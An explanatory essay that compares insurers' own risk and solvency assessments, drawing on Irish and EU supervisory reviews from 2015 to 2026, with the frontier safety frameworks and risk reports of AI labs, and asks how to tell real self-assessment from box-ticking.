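# Lessons from insurers' own risk assessments for the safety frameworks of frontier AI labs

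## What insurers and AI labs write about their own risks

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's own forward-looking assessment of its risks and of the capital it needs to bear them. The insurer reports it to its supervisor, the public authority that oversees insurers. The European Union, the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore and South Africa all require some version of it, and insurers usually repeat it every year. Since September 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published comparable documents about the risk that their models could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. A frontier safety framework is a lab's written policy on how it will assess and limit such risks. A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab argues how large the risks from its models are, given its safeguards.

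In both industries, the firm that earns money by taking the risk also writes the assessment of it. The assessment may inform what the firm does next, or it may be box-ticking, where the firm produces the required document without learning or changing anything. Insurance supervisors have read Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) reports for about a decade and have published a good deal on which of the two they found. The labs' documents are newer, and far fewer outsiders have examined them.

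### Why a capital formula was not enough

An insurer's capital is what it owns beyond what it expects to owe its policyholders. It absorbs losses when claims or investments turn out worse than planned. European Union law sets a minimum, the solvency capital requirement (SCR), calibrated to the risk of large losses over one year. Most European insurers calculate their SCR with a standard formula set by regulators. A formula treats every insurer alike and gives the supervisor solid legal grounds to step in when an insurer breaches the requirement, but it often reacts late.

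A working group of European supervisors, chaired by Paul Sharma of the United Kingdom's Financial Services Authority, studied insurers that had failed or nearly failed between 1996 and 2001. McDonnell (2002), in *Prudential Supervision of Insurance Undertakings*, set out the findings, including those of 21 detailed case studies. In almost all of these cases, the trouble began inside the firm, with managers who lacked the skills for the job or who gave way to bad decisions by a parent company. Poor controls followed, then a bad risk decision, and then a storm or market fall that turned the decision into a loss. One insurer of financial guarantees had invested in commercial property, so a deep depression brought heavy claims and cut the value of its investments at the same time. Others had bought too little reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. A few may have knowingly accepted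 the risk of a once-in-a-century loss, but more often the firm had misjudged its exposure.

Capital runs short near the end of such a chain. McDonnell concluded that weak capital is a useful warning but rarely an early one, and the group's survey of near misses found a significant number of problems that supervisors could spot, and even resolve, long before a firm breached a threshold. The group had looked only at firms in trouble, so its cases cannot show how often poor management leads to failure. It still wanted to keep capital rules. Bad management is hard to detect and harder to prove, and a supervisor who acts on that judgement invites a legal challenge. The group wanted supervisors to look at both how firms manage risk and how much capital they hold.

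The United Kingdom acted first. In 2005 its Financial Services Authority began requiring insurers to evaluate their own risks and report the capital they believed they needed, according to NAMIC's *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a page from an American insurance trade association. The European Union later wrote the idea into Solvency II, its insurance law. By then, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, had described the exercise under its present name. The IAIS's *Guidance paper on enterprise risk management for capital adequacy and solvency purposes* (2007) gives the prime purpose of an ORSA as telling the insurer's board and senior managers whether the firm's risk management and solvency are adequate and likely to remain so, with its use to the supervisor secondary.

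American regulators had a further reason to require these assessments. In the 2008 financial crisis, losses at a non-insurance unit of AIG in London put the whole insurance group in distress. NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, a page by the association of US state insurance regulators, describes how the episode exposed gaps in their view of groups. Their ORSA therefore aims to improve risk management and to show risk and capital across the group. Regulators now receive about 300 reports a year. In 2026 the NAIC was revising its guidance so that insurers would show how much each main risk contributes to their capital needs, because one overall ratio can hide which risks drive it.

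Some insurers evidently did not conduct risk assessments before a rule required them. *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (Pooser and Walker, 2015) cites a survey in which about 40% of the responding insurers said they would begin conducting risk assessments as a result of the ORSA. The figure is rough because the survey recorded intentions and came from Pooser and Walker's own university and a consulting firm that sells ORSA services.

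### An ORSA step by step

EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, gives the fullest description of the process. Its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) contains guidelines on what an ORSA should achieve and lets each insurer design its own method.

An insurer's own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) starts from its business plan, which sets out what the firm intends to sell over the next few years, how fast it expects to grow and where it will invest. The plan shapes the firm's risks, so an insurer considering a major step, such as a new line of business, should work out how the step would affect its risks and capital before it decides. If its risks change significantly, the insurer should carry out a new ORSA outside the yearly cycle.

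Next the firm lists its risks and judges which are large enough to need full analysis, which is called a materiality assessment. The IAIS guidance of 2007 names five categories as a minimum: underwriting (the risk in the policies themselves), credit, market, operational and liquidity risk. EIOPA adds that the list must include risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to the firm's reputation. A risk that the firm leaves out at this step will not appear in any later calculation. American insurers must be ready to explain why they believe their list is complete, but Pooser and Walker found only examples of material risks in the regulators' ORSA documents, with no definition.

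The firm then makes its own estimate of the capital it needs. It may hold capital against a risk, reduce the risk, for example through reinsurance, or do both. It also has to check whether the standard formula suits it by comparing each of the formula's assumptions with its own business. EIOPA points out that comparing the firm's own total with the legal requirement is not enough, because the two figures may rest on different time horizons or levels of caution. If the formula fits poorly, the firm can change its business, apply to use some parameters of its own, or build its own model.

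A stress test calculates what a chosen bad event would do to the firm. A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to the events that would cause it, which makes it harder to choose only comfortable scenarios. During EIOPA's consultation, insurers objected that the law did not prescribe scenario testing. EIOPA answered that a firm cannot be sure it is prepared unless its scenarios include highly unfavourable ones. It also wants firms to test their remedies. For example, a plan to raise new capital after a disaster has to allow for other insurers trying to raise money at the same time.

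Insurers use all this to project their capital over the planning period, typically three to five years, while the SCR is based on a single year. In 2007 the IAIS asked insurers that forecast with models to back-test them as far as practicable, by comparing past forecasts with what then happened.

The board steers how staff carry out the assessment and then challenges the results, including the assumptions behind the legal capital figure. The firm keeps a record of that challenge. The IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) gives an example in which the risk management function runs the process, the head of the actuarial function may validate the results independently, a risk committee questions them, the board approves the capital targets, and internal audit gives an opinion on the procedures.

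Insurers produce a standing policy for the ORSA, a record of each assessment, an internal report and a report for the supervisor. The record should be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work. EIOPA states bluntly that an insurer cannot comply just by producing a report or filling in templates.

The supervisor replies, usually with a letter on strengths and weaknesses and sometimes with a meeting with the board. The IAIS suggests comparing each report with the last one and requiring insurers to submit reports with tracked changes. A supervisor may also conduct a thematic review, which examines one subject across many firms and usually ends in general feedback to the industry. One recurring difficulty is that inexperienced insurers often outsource their first ORSA, which can leave them with a report but little expertise of their own. Another is that insurers that fear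 punishment for what they disclose have a reason to disclose less, although the supervisor most needs the unflattering information.

### Two insurers and their solvency ratios

The IAIS note includes two invented insurers, each with a solvency ratio, which is the capital the firm has as a percentage of the capital it must have. An insurer at 100% just meets the requirement.

| | Life insurer | Non-life insurer |
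|---|---|---|
| Solvency ratio now | 145% | 180% |
| The firm's own target | 160% | 150% |
| Ratio after the shock tested | 120% (interest rates) | 90% (claims) |
| Risk it rates high | Old IT systems, recent cyber incidents | Weather claims, limited reinsurance |
| Planned mitigations | Diversify investments, upgrade IT | Expand into other regions, upgrade IT |

The non-life insurer looks much stronger on today's ratios, at 30 points above its target, while the life insurer is 15 points below its own. In the stress tests, however, the non-life insurer's ratio falls below the legal minimum, while the life insurer's falls but stays above it.

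Suppose the non-life insurer's legal requirement is €100 million and the shock does not change it. The firm then holds €180 million and loses half of it, €90 million, in the claims shock, which leaves it €10 million short of the requirement. If the firm had held only its target of 150%, the same shock would have left it at 60%, so the target does not protect the firm against its own scenario.

A reverse stress test calculates how large a loss would bring the ratio down to 100%, using up the whole margin. On the same numbers, that loss is €80 million, about a ninth smaller than the one tested.

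The planned mitigations do little about this. Upgrading the IT systems addresses manual claims processing, which the firm itself rates as a medium risk. Expanding into new regions could help if storms there seldom coincide with storms at home. But it could equally add weather exposure to a firm that already struggles to find reinsurance, and a larger book of business normally raises the capital requirement.

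A useful ORSA would set out the board's options. The firm needs €10 million more capital, or reinsurance that cuts the loss by €10 million, to end the shock at 100%. Reinsurance would have to absorb €60 million of the €90 million loss for the firm to end at its 150% target. If reinsurers will not sell that much at a price the firm can afford, the board can raise premiums in exposed areas, write fewer policies there or hold back dividends. It can also accept the risk, provided it records how likely it thinks the event is and how the firm would restore its capital afterwards. The expansion should wait until someone has run the claims shock on the enlarged business. If the board sees the 90% result and approves the original plan unchanged without giving a reason, the firm has gained nothing from the calculation.

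### Frameworks and risk reports

The labs' frameworks have a fairly standard structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Most frameworks begin with threat models, accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. The most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A lab uses these to set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or further assessment. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training in creating a known biological threat. One way for it to reach "Critical" is to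 carry out the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind works backwards, much as in a reverse stress test. It identifies the main paths to severe harm and then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

Evaluations then test how close a model has come to a threshold. A weak test makes a model look safer than it is, so testers try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. Only seven of the twelve frameworks had a provision on elicitation.

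The safeguards come in two groups. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the lab's controls. Deployment measures limit what users can get the model to do. Decision rules specify which safeguards each evaluation result requires. In OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

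All twelve frameworks that METR examined had provisions on accountability, such as internal oversight or reporting, and on updating the framework, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These counts record only whether a framework contains an element, so a vague sentence counts the same as a strict rule. They also go out of date quickly, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR examined.

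A framework consists largely of promises about what the lab will do if a model can do certain things. In a risk report, the lab assesses particular models as of a particular date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a risk report every three to six months and distinguishes it from a system card, the document a lab publishes with a new model. The report is to cover what the models can do, how someone could misuse them or how they could go wrong on their own, and how well the safeguards work. The lab uses this information to estimate the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic published the first report under this design in February 2026.

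Insurers have the same two documents. The standing ORSA policy, like a lab's framework, sets out how and when the firm will assess itself, and each ORSA, like a lab's risk report, applies the policy to the year's facts. A good policy or framework doesn't guarantee a good assessment. Several governments now require labs to have frameworks by law. Unlike insurers, labs have no agreed unit for reporting risk. Anyone can see that 90% is below 100%, but a lab's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low comes as an argument, which readers have to follow to know whether it holds.

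### Five questions about any self-assessment

Five questions help to tell a useful assessment from box-ticking, for an insurer or a lab.

1. Is the content specific to the firm? If a competitor could put its own name on the document and file it, the document holds no information about either of them. Standard templates make this more likely, though they also make reports easier to compare. Supervisors differ on them: the IAIS describes some that prescribe no template because the assessment is the insurer's own, and others that supply one to guide smaller insurers and withdraw it as reports improve.

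2. Could the tests have come out badly? A scenario so mild that every firm survives it cannot warn anyone. The 90% counts in the invented insurer's favour here, since the firm ran a test that it could fail and reported the failure. A lab's evaluation falls short if the testers made little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or if the lab set the threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it.

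3. Are past forecasts checked? Catastrophes are rare, so neither an insurer nor a lab can back-test its estimate of the worst case against many real ones. Both make smaller predictions that they can check within a year or two. An insurer forecasts claims, growth and capital. A lab forecasts when its models will reach a threshold and how well its safeguards will hold up against attack. A firm that never returns to these has no means of knowing whether its judgement is any good.

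4. Did a decision change? EIOPA expects the results to bear on at least three things: how the insurer manages its capital, its business plan and the design of its products. This is the most telling of the five and the hardest to answer from outside. A sound plan may survive an honest test, so an unchanged plan proves nothing by itself. A firm may also credit the assessment with a decision it had already taken. The best evidence is a dated record that shows what the firm intended beforehand, what it learned and what it then did differently.

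5. Did someone able to object examine it? That person needs access to the underlying material, enough knowledge to find the weak point, and a position from which an objection costs the firm something. Inside the firm this is the board's task. But the failures that McDonnell described mostly began with the people in charge, which is a reason to want a reader from outside as well. For an insurer that reader is the supervisor, who can demand more information and, in the end, more capital. For a lab it may be an outside reviewer, a body independent of the lab that examines a risk report, often with access to unpublished material. Such a reviewer can publish a disagreement, but unless a law or the lab's own rules provide for it, the lab may release the model anyway.

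## Ireland: repeated reviews from 2015 to 2026

The Central Bank of Ireland supervises the country's insurers, many of which belong to large international groups. Since 2015 it has repeatedly reviewed either their ORSAs or the climate work that feeds into them, and told the whole industry what it found. The later reviews therefore give some idea of how insurers responded to the earlier feedback.

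### The first trial reports

Before Solvency II took effect in January 2016, Irish insurers wrote trial versions of the ORSA under the name "forward looking assessment of own risks". Sylvia Cronin, the Central Bank of Ireland's director of insurance supervision, gave feedback on the 2014 reports in *Forward Looking Assessment of Own Risks* (2015), a letter to chief executives dated 13 May.

At some insurers the board had only reviewed the document, but Cronin wanted boards to direct the exercise. At some insurers that belonged to a group, the parent company had largely determined the process and the format of the report. The central bank would accept a group report only if it captured the material risks of the Irish company. A group report can easily miss these, because a loss that would bankrupt a small subsidiary may be minor for the parent.

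Some reports left out significant risks. Cronin's examples were pension, reputational, group, liquidity, operational, cyber, expense and strategic risk. Insurers also relied very heavily on the standard formula, or on an internal model if they had one, and in general had not properly assessed how far their own risks departed from its assumptions. The two faults are probably related, because the standard formula has no charge for reputational or strategic risk, and an insurer that takes its list of risks from the formula will miss them. The reports also concentrated on the short term, although the central bank had asked in its guidelines for a medium- or long-term view where appropriate.

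These were first attempts, and the central bank did not yet require every part of the assessment. For example, until the 2015 round, larger insurers did not have to assess whether they would meet the capital requirements continuously. The letter uses phrases such as "certain undertakings" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many boards had merely reviewed the report.

Inspectors then visited some small insurers in the first half of 2016 and looked at their ORSA reports, among other things. They found areas that needed attention, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *CBI Insurance Quarterly* (2016). The Central Bank also reminded directors in its *Insurance Quarterly Newsletter* (2016) that they had to certify the ORSA report. Signing the report makes it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing of its contents, but a board can sign it even if it has seen only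 the finished document.

### Group loans and IT risk

The June edition of the Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) describes two exercises that compared insurers' opinions of their own risks with the supervisor's.

One review covered reinsurance and loans between Irish insurers and other companies in their groups. Most of the insurers, including some with otherwise good risk management, had paid too little attention to the risks of these dealings. Some had placed more money with their group than all the capital they counted towards their SCR, so the group's failure could have wiped out that capital. Many investment policies limited how much the insurer could place with outsiders but set no limit for the group, and the ORSAs contained little evidence that insurers had tested what would happen if a related company failed.

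Most of these insurers rated the risk of group distress as low. An insurer that rates its parent as safe won't test what would happen if the parent failed, so it never gets a result that might change the rating.

In the other exercise, a questionnaire sent in November 2020, 108 insurers rated their exposure to IT risks and the quality of their controls. The central bank judged that about a quarter underrated their exposure to IT outsourcing and up to half underrated the risk from changes to their systems. About a quarter also reported low maturity in basic security controls, such as keeping an inventory of IT equipment. Because controls depend on one another (a firm cannot protect a server it doesn't know it has), the central bank suspected that insurers had overrated their other security controls.

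The questionnaire was separate from the ORSA but required the same kind of judgement, and it is one of the few Irish exercises with published proportions. Supervisors judged the answers against their own opinion, not later losses, and may have been too strict. Still, if insurers had simply found the questions difficult, they should have overrated their exposure about as often as they underrated it, but the central bank reported only underrating.

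### The 2021 thematic review

Later in 2021 the Central Bank of Ireland carried out a thematic review of ORSA reports from insurers it classes as high or medium-high impact, meaning those whose failure would do the most damage. Stephen Marrey, a senior supervisor, set out the results in the December edition of the bank's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021).

Most of these insurers now had a well-established process, and many covered the expected subjects in suitable detail, a clear improvement on the trial reports. But supervisors worked from the reports alone, so the improvement they found was in what insurers wrote.

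The stress tests were less convincing because many insurers tested one risk at a time and gave too little thought to how several might occur together. The Covid-19 pandemic had just shown that one event could affect an insurer's investments, its claims and possibly its sales. Testing risks separately can hide a failure. For example, an insurer with €80 million more than its SCR could absorb either a €50 million investment loss or €50 million of extra claims, but both in the same year would leave it €20 million below its SCR.

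Many insurers also assumed that their group would rescue them after a severe shock, with capital, cash or continued use of its IT systems. The central bank called this "blanket reliance". A shock large enough to threaten the Irish company may well hit the parent at the same time. The central bank asked insurers to work out whether the help was feasible and to run scenarios in which support from the group, or from reinsurers, came under strain. In its work on group loans, it had already told boards to find out where their company stood in the group's order of priority.

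Some insurers attached a record of the ORSA process to their report. It covered the board's discussions and challenges, the decisions in which the board had used the ORSA, and the actions that followed. The Central Bank of Ireland found these records useful because they showed how far the ORSA was part of the firm's risk management. Insurers have to keep a record of each assessment anyway, so attaching it takes little extra work. The record gives an outsider some evidence of whether the ORSA changed a decision, although a firm can still write up its minutes to please the supervisor.

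### Reverse stress tests that could not fail

Some of the reverse stress tests in the 2021 review threatened neither the SCR nor the minimum capital requirement (MCR), a lower floor at which an insurer risks losing its licence. A reverse stress test is meant to start from failure, so one that leaves the firm in good health is a mislabelled ordinary stress test.

The invented non-life insurer from the IAIS note shows what such a test leaves out. In the earlier example, it had €180 million of capital against an SCR of €100 million. If its MCR is €40 million, a proper reverse stress test would show that a loss of €80 million brings the firm down to its SCR and a loss of €140 million to its MCR. The firm would then describe events that could cause losses of that size, such as two severe storms in a year when a large reinsurer fails to pay. A test with a loss of €50 million leaves the firm with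 capital at 130% of its SCR. The board learns that the firm can survive that loss, but doesn't learn which losses would be too large.

If a very well capitalised insurer believes that no plausible event could ruin it, it should still report in the test how large a loss would do so and why it considers such a loss implausible. The board can then question those reasons and revisit them if circumstances change.

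The error also affects recovery planning. Irish insurers must write a recovery plan that lists what they could do under an assumed severe stress. The central bank had explained in June 2021 that the reverse stress test in the ORSA should show how severe a stress has to be to breach the capital requirements. An insurer that has never found that level has little basis for choosing the stress in its recovery plan.

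The central bank did not publish how many insurers had made this mistake. Even a few cases matter, because these were among the country's largest insurers, Solvency II had been in effect for five years, and anyone who compared the test's result with its purpose could have seen the problem. Either no board member made that comparison or nobody acted on it.

### The central bank's back-test

Few insurers in the 2021 review had compared their past projections with what then happened, so the Central Bank of Ireland did this for some of them. It took the base case (the projection that assumes no shock) from earlier ORSAs and compared the projected SCR and own funds with the actual figures.

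The insurers tended to overestimate their future SCR and underestimate their future own funds. The central bank thought they might have overestimated their sales, which would raise the projected SCR because a larger business needs more capital. It thought they might also have underestimated what they would earn on each sale, which would lower the projected own funds.

Both errors lower the projected solvency ratio. Suppose an insurer projects an SCR of €100 million and own funds of €150 million, a ratio of 150%. If the SCR turns out to be €90 million and own funds €160 million, the actual ratio is about 178%. Errors in this direction are prudent because a board that expects 150% will be more careful about paying dividends or taking on new risks than one that expects 178%. If the errors ran the other way, the board might pay out money that the firm later needed.

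The result counts in the insurers' favour, because on this measure they erred towards caution, where one might expect a firm that writes its own assessment to flatter itself. But the central bank did not publish the number of insurers in its sample or the size of the errors. It also tested only the base case, so an insurer's forecast for an ordinary year could be cautious while the stress test in the same report was far too mild.

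A favourable ratio isn't always good news either. An insurer that loses customers needs less capital, so its solvency ratio can beat the forecast because its business plan has failed. Forecasts that miss in the same direction year after year also suggest that nobody is correcting them. If the base case is always too pessimistic, managers may learn to discount it, even in a year when it is right. The central bank asked insurers to run the comparison themselves and use it to make their projections more reliable, but it did not ask them to become less cautious.

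The method needs only old reports and current figures, which every insurer already has. Yet few insurers used it, which suggests that the others treated each year's projection as finished once they had filed it.

### Climate change as a new risk

Climate change tested whether insurers would apply what they had learned to a new subject. In its September 2019 *Insurance Newsletter*, the Central Bank of Ireland asked them to look further ahead on climate than they usually did in business planning, and to include robust analysis in the ORSA if their exposure was material. It issued draft guidance in August 2022 and final guidance in March 2023. When the final guidance came out, the Irish Examiner's *Central Bank urges insurance firms to shield themselves against risks* reported that only 20% of insurers had fully integrated climate risk into their management framework.

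The central bank published the findings of its climate reviews in its quarterly newsletter, which Irish law firms summarise for their clients. The 2022 review covered the ORSAs of 39 life insurers, non-life insurers and reinsurers. According to William Fry's *Central Bank Updates (Re)Insurers On Key Regulatory Developments* (2022), the bank asked the industry to consider indirect effects, look beyond the current planning period, and connect the climate assessment to business strategy. The last request was meant to get insurers to manage or reduce the risks instead of only monitoring them, according to Arthur Cox's *CBI insurance newsletter for September 2022* (2022).

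Insurers struggled longest with indirect effects. If a storm destroys insured houses, the claims are a direct effect. Indirect effects may follow if reinsurers raise their prices, the parent company has less capital to spare or customers change what they buy. In 2023 the central bank found that some insurers had given indirect effects little thought, although these could prove larger than the direct ones (Arthur Cox, *CBI publishes insurance newsletter for September 2023*, 2023). Its 2024 review of materiality assessments at 29 firms led to the same criticism. Arthur Cox (2024) gives the example of insurers that relied on reinsurance without considering that climate change could weaken the reinsurers too. In December 2025, after reviewing a new group of firms, the central bank still found the analysis of indirect effects weak (William Fry, *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance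 Newsletter for 2025*, 2025).

An old problem with the capital formula also recurred. The standard formula's charge for natural catastrophes did not include Irish floods. According to A&L Goodbody's *Combatting climate risk* (2024), the central bank observed in June 2024 that insurers with Irish flood risk had failed to note this gap. This was a large omission for a company that insures Irish homes against floods. Two months earlier, EIOPA had proposed adding Irish floods to the formula. That change would close the gap but would not make insurers check for others.

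Insurers again used mild scenarios, this time for reinsurance, which had become much more expensive. Most considered a further tightening of the market in their 2022 ORSAs, but according to Matheson's *FIG Top 5 at 5* (2023), the shocks they tested were not much more severe than what had actually happened.

In 2023 few firms had carried out the broad materiality assessments that the guidance called for. A year later, Matheson's *FIG Top 5 at 5* (2024) reported that most of the 29 firms had made good efforts to follow the guidance. The stronger assessments started from a clear baseline scenario, covered every category of risk over all time horizons, and reached a definite conclusion on whether climate risk was material. But these efforts mattered less than the failings of the weaker assessments, where firms had not done enough to question whether their conclusions were reasonable or to use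 them in strategic decisions.

In the 2025 review, the central bank accepted that consultants might help at first but wanted insurers to take over the process in the long term, according to William Fry.

In March 2026 the central bank reported on how boards and managers oversee climate risk. William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026) describes the good practice the bank found, including making climate a standing item on board agendas and training directors. Insurers needed to do better at defining risk indicators and reporting them regularly to the board. Defining an indicator is harder than adding an agenda item, because the board has to decide what would worry it. The central bank also reminded Irish insurers to adapt their groups' sustainability policies to their own exposures, which closely resembles Cronin's request in 2015.

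### Which faults faded

The table sets the main faults side by side. "Not mentioned" means only that the published feedback did not raise the fault.

| Fault | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 to 2026 | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board only reviews the report | Some boards | Process well established in most firms | Climate conclusions need more challenge (2024) | Faded, then a related fault with climate |
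| Group material replaces local analysis | Some firms | Blanket reliance on group support | Firms must adapt group climate work (2024, 2026) | Persisted |
| Significant risks missing | Eight examples | Many firms cover the expected subjects | Indirect climate effects missing or weak (2022 to 2025) | Faded, then a new form |
| Heavy reliance on the capital formula | Very high | Not mentioned | Firms overlook missing flood charge (2024) | New form |
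| Short horizon | General problem | Not mentioned as a general fault | Firms must look past the planning period (2022); stronger firms cover all horizons (2024) | New form, some progress |
| Stress tests too mild | Not mentioned | Some reverse stress tests breach nothing | Reinsurance shocks close to real events (2023) | Persisted |
| Past forecasts unchecked | First reports, nothing to check | Few firms check | Not mentioned | Unknown |
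| Weak link to decisions | Firms must embed the process | Some firms supply a useful record | Climate work has too little effect on strategy (2022 to 2024) | Persisted |

Insurers seem to have been best at correcting faults that needed only a procedure or an extra chapter. They set up a process, covered more risks and eventually wrote materiality assessments for climate. Correcting the faults that lasted would mostly have required them to doubt something they depended on, such as their parent company's money, their reinsurer's cover or their own business plan. This interpretation is based on short published feedback, and someone who read the underlying reports might sort the faults differently.

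### What reviews without a control group can show

The central bank gave its general feedback to the whole industry, so there is no comparison group of Irish insurers that didn't receive it. Solvency II also became law for the whole market soon after the 2015 letter. Insurers may have improved by 2021 because of the letter, because of the law, or because they had by then written several ORSAs and hired people who knew how. The reviews show that the reports improved, but not how much each of these causes contributed.

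The faults that persisted are easier to interpret. If insurers keep making a mistake after the supervisor has described it to the whole industry, describing it was not enough to end it, though the mistake might have been more common without the feedback.

The reviews also differ too much to show a trend. In 2021 supervisors read reports from the most important insurers, while the 29 firms reviewed in 2024 came from every impact class. The central bank's expectations rose over the same years, so an assessment that supervisors would have praised in 2015 might have drawn criticism in 2024. Supervisors also choose what to write about, so a fault can disappear from the feedback because they have moved on to another subject.

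The climate reviews of 2024 and 2025 come closest to a fair test of whether general feedback works. In 2025 the central bank reviewed firms that it had not covered in 2024. But the guidance had been public since March 2023, and the criticism of the first 29 firms had been public for more than a year when the 2025 results appeared. The new group's analysis of indirect effects was still weak. This suggests that insurers learn slowly from criticism of their competitors, though some may have written their assessments before that criticism was published.

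The central bank could make such reviews comparable with little extra work. It would score both groups on the same questions, return to the first group a year later, and publish the counts. If the firms that had received individual feedback then did better than the newcomers, the difference would be some evidence of the review's effect, especially if the central bank had chosen at random which firms to review first. It has not announced any such plan. According to its *Communications* page, the Central Bank of Ireland dropped the June 2026 newsletter while it reviewed how it communicates with the industry, and expected to publish supervisory insights later in the year.

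## The European Union: the 2017 assessment, the pandemic and climate risk

The Irish reviews cover one national market, but EIOPA has looked at ORSAs across Europe. It assessed the first reports under Solvency II in 2017, set out in 2021 what ORSAs should cover during the Covid-19 pandemic, and reported in 2025 on how insurers used climate scenarios.

### What the law requires and what a supervisor can do

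Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive requires every insurer to assess:

- how much capital it needs, given its own risks, the limits it has set on them and its business strategy;
- whether it continuously meets its capital requirements and sets aside enough to pay the claims it expects;
- how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind its SCR.

The insurer must take the results into account in its strategic decisions and report them to its supervisor.

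The same article rules out using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement. If an insurer with an SCR of €100 million concludes that it needs €130 million, its legal requirement stays at €100 million. If the requirement rose to match, insurers would have a strong reason to report a low figure. The drawback is that a careless ORSA carries no automatic penalty.

A supervisor that receives a poor ORSA usually starts by giving feedback. Under Article 36 of the directive, it can also order the insurer to correct the weaknesses. If that fails, it may be able to impose an extra capital requirement (a capital add-on). Article 37, reproduced in EIOPA's *Capital add-on*, allows this only in exceptional circumstances and requires the supervisor to state its reasons.

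One ground for a capital add-on is governance so far below the legal standard that the insurer cannot properly identify, measure and manage its risks. The supervisor must also conclude that other measures are unlikely to fix the problem in time. Under the directive, the ORSA is part of governance, so a very poor one could contribute to such a finding. The add-on must be proportionate to the risks the failings create. The supervisor reviews it at least once a year and removes it when the insurer has corrected the failings. EIOPA's *Statistical update CAO* breaks add-ons down by country and legal ground, but the governance ground covers much more than the ORSA. The figures therefore cannot show how many insurers had to hold more capital because they assessed their own risks badly.

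A supervisor can also impose a capital add-on if an insurer's risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions, and if ordering the insurer to build its own model would be inappropriate, has not worked or has not yet produced one. Insurers report the size of this difference themselves under Article 45. The possibility of an add-on gives them a reason to report no gap, although the other conditions make an add-on unlikely.

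### The first official reports

On 19 June 2017 EIOPA published its assessment of the first ORSAs under Solvency II, based on national supervisors' findings. Most insurers had made good progress, according to EIOPA (2017). Bernardino, EIOPA's chairman, wrote in *Learning lessons from Solvency II* that the vast majority had working internal processes that involved the right people. Small insurers had more difficulty, particularly with their ORSA policies and data quality. EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a presentation to Irish actuaries, adds that insurers generally looked far enough ahead, unlike the Irish trial reports.

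The weaknesses were otherwise much like those in Ireland. EIOPA wanted board members to direct the assessment and use it in strategic decisions. Some insurers left out risks, especially ones that are hard to quantify. Insurers relied too heavily on the standard formula, and their stress tests, including reverse stress tests, needed to improve.

Bernardino also reported that many risk assessments had no link to the insurer's business model or to any action by its managers. This is probably the most serious finding, because someone who knows little about an insurer can write a list of risks unconnected to its business. EIOPA saw a similar danger in the solvency reports that insurers publish each year, which describe their ORSA process. In December 2017 it told insurers that this description had to do more than repeat the law.

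EIOPA published no counts, and its presentation describes the findings only as a general trend in what supervisors observed. Most of the faults could also have arisen because insurers were new to the ORSA. EIOPA advised them in the presentation to expect several attempts before producing a good one. But the Irish review of 2021 still found weak stress tests after five years, so time alone did not fix that fault everywhere.

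EIOPA (2020), advising the European Commission on changes to Solvency II, viewed the regime favourably overall and concluded that insurers had significantly strengthened their governance and their capacity to manage risk. This judgement carries some weight because EIOPA hears from supervisors in every member state. But it covers all of Solvency II, including new capital rules and reporting templates, so we can infer little from it about how much the ORSA contributed.

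### Why copying the formula defeats the test

An insurer that relies on the standard formula in its ORSA is using the formula to check itself. To see what this can hide, consider how the formula combines risks. It first calculates a capital charge for each type of risk. It doesn't simply add the charges together, because the worst year for investments is seldom also the worst year for claims. For two risks with charges A and B, the total is

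√(A² + B² + 2rAB)

where r, the correlation, expresses how strongly the two risks tend to go wrong together. The formula sets r at 0.25 for market risk and non-life insurance risk.

Suppose an insurer like the one McDonnell described, where a depression hit both the financial guarantees and the property, has a charge of €60 million for each risk. With the formula's r of 0.25, it needs about €95 million. If its own experience suggests that 0.75 is more accurate, it needs about €112 million, so the formula understates its needs by about €17 million. The insurer will miss this gap if it copies the formula into its ORSA, because both calculations will then give €95 million.

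Stress tests have the same problem if the insurer takes the scenarios from the formula. They then show how the firm would cope with events its SCR already covers, and leave out events the formula's designers did not consider.

Agreement with the formula can still be a sound result. A motor insurer whose business resembles the European average may compare each of the formula's assumptions with its own data and find no important difference. In its presentation, EIOPA told supervisors to look for a comparison of the formula's assumptions with the insurer's own for each category of risk. An insurer that has made this comparison can say which of its assumptions came closest to failing.

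Insurers probably had several reasons to copy the formula's figure. It is already available, the supervisor accepts it for legal purposes, and copying it cannot reveal the kind of gap that might lead to a capital add-on.

### The pandemic and updates outside the annual cycle

Covid-19 gave supervisors a rare chance to check ORSAs against a real catastrophe that reached every insurer at about the same time. They already had insurers' pre-2020 reports, so they could have counted how many included a pandemic scenario and compared the losses in those scenarios with actual losses.

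EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021) contains no such count. In the news item released with the statement on 19 July 2021, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), EIOPA said it expected that most insurers had captured such a scenario "by now", well over a year into the pandemic. Adding a scenario in 2020 or 2021 shows that an insurer reacted to the pandemic, but not whether its earlier ORSAs had prepared it.

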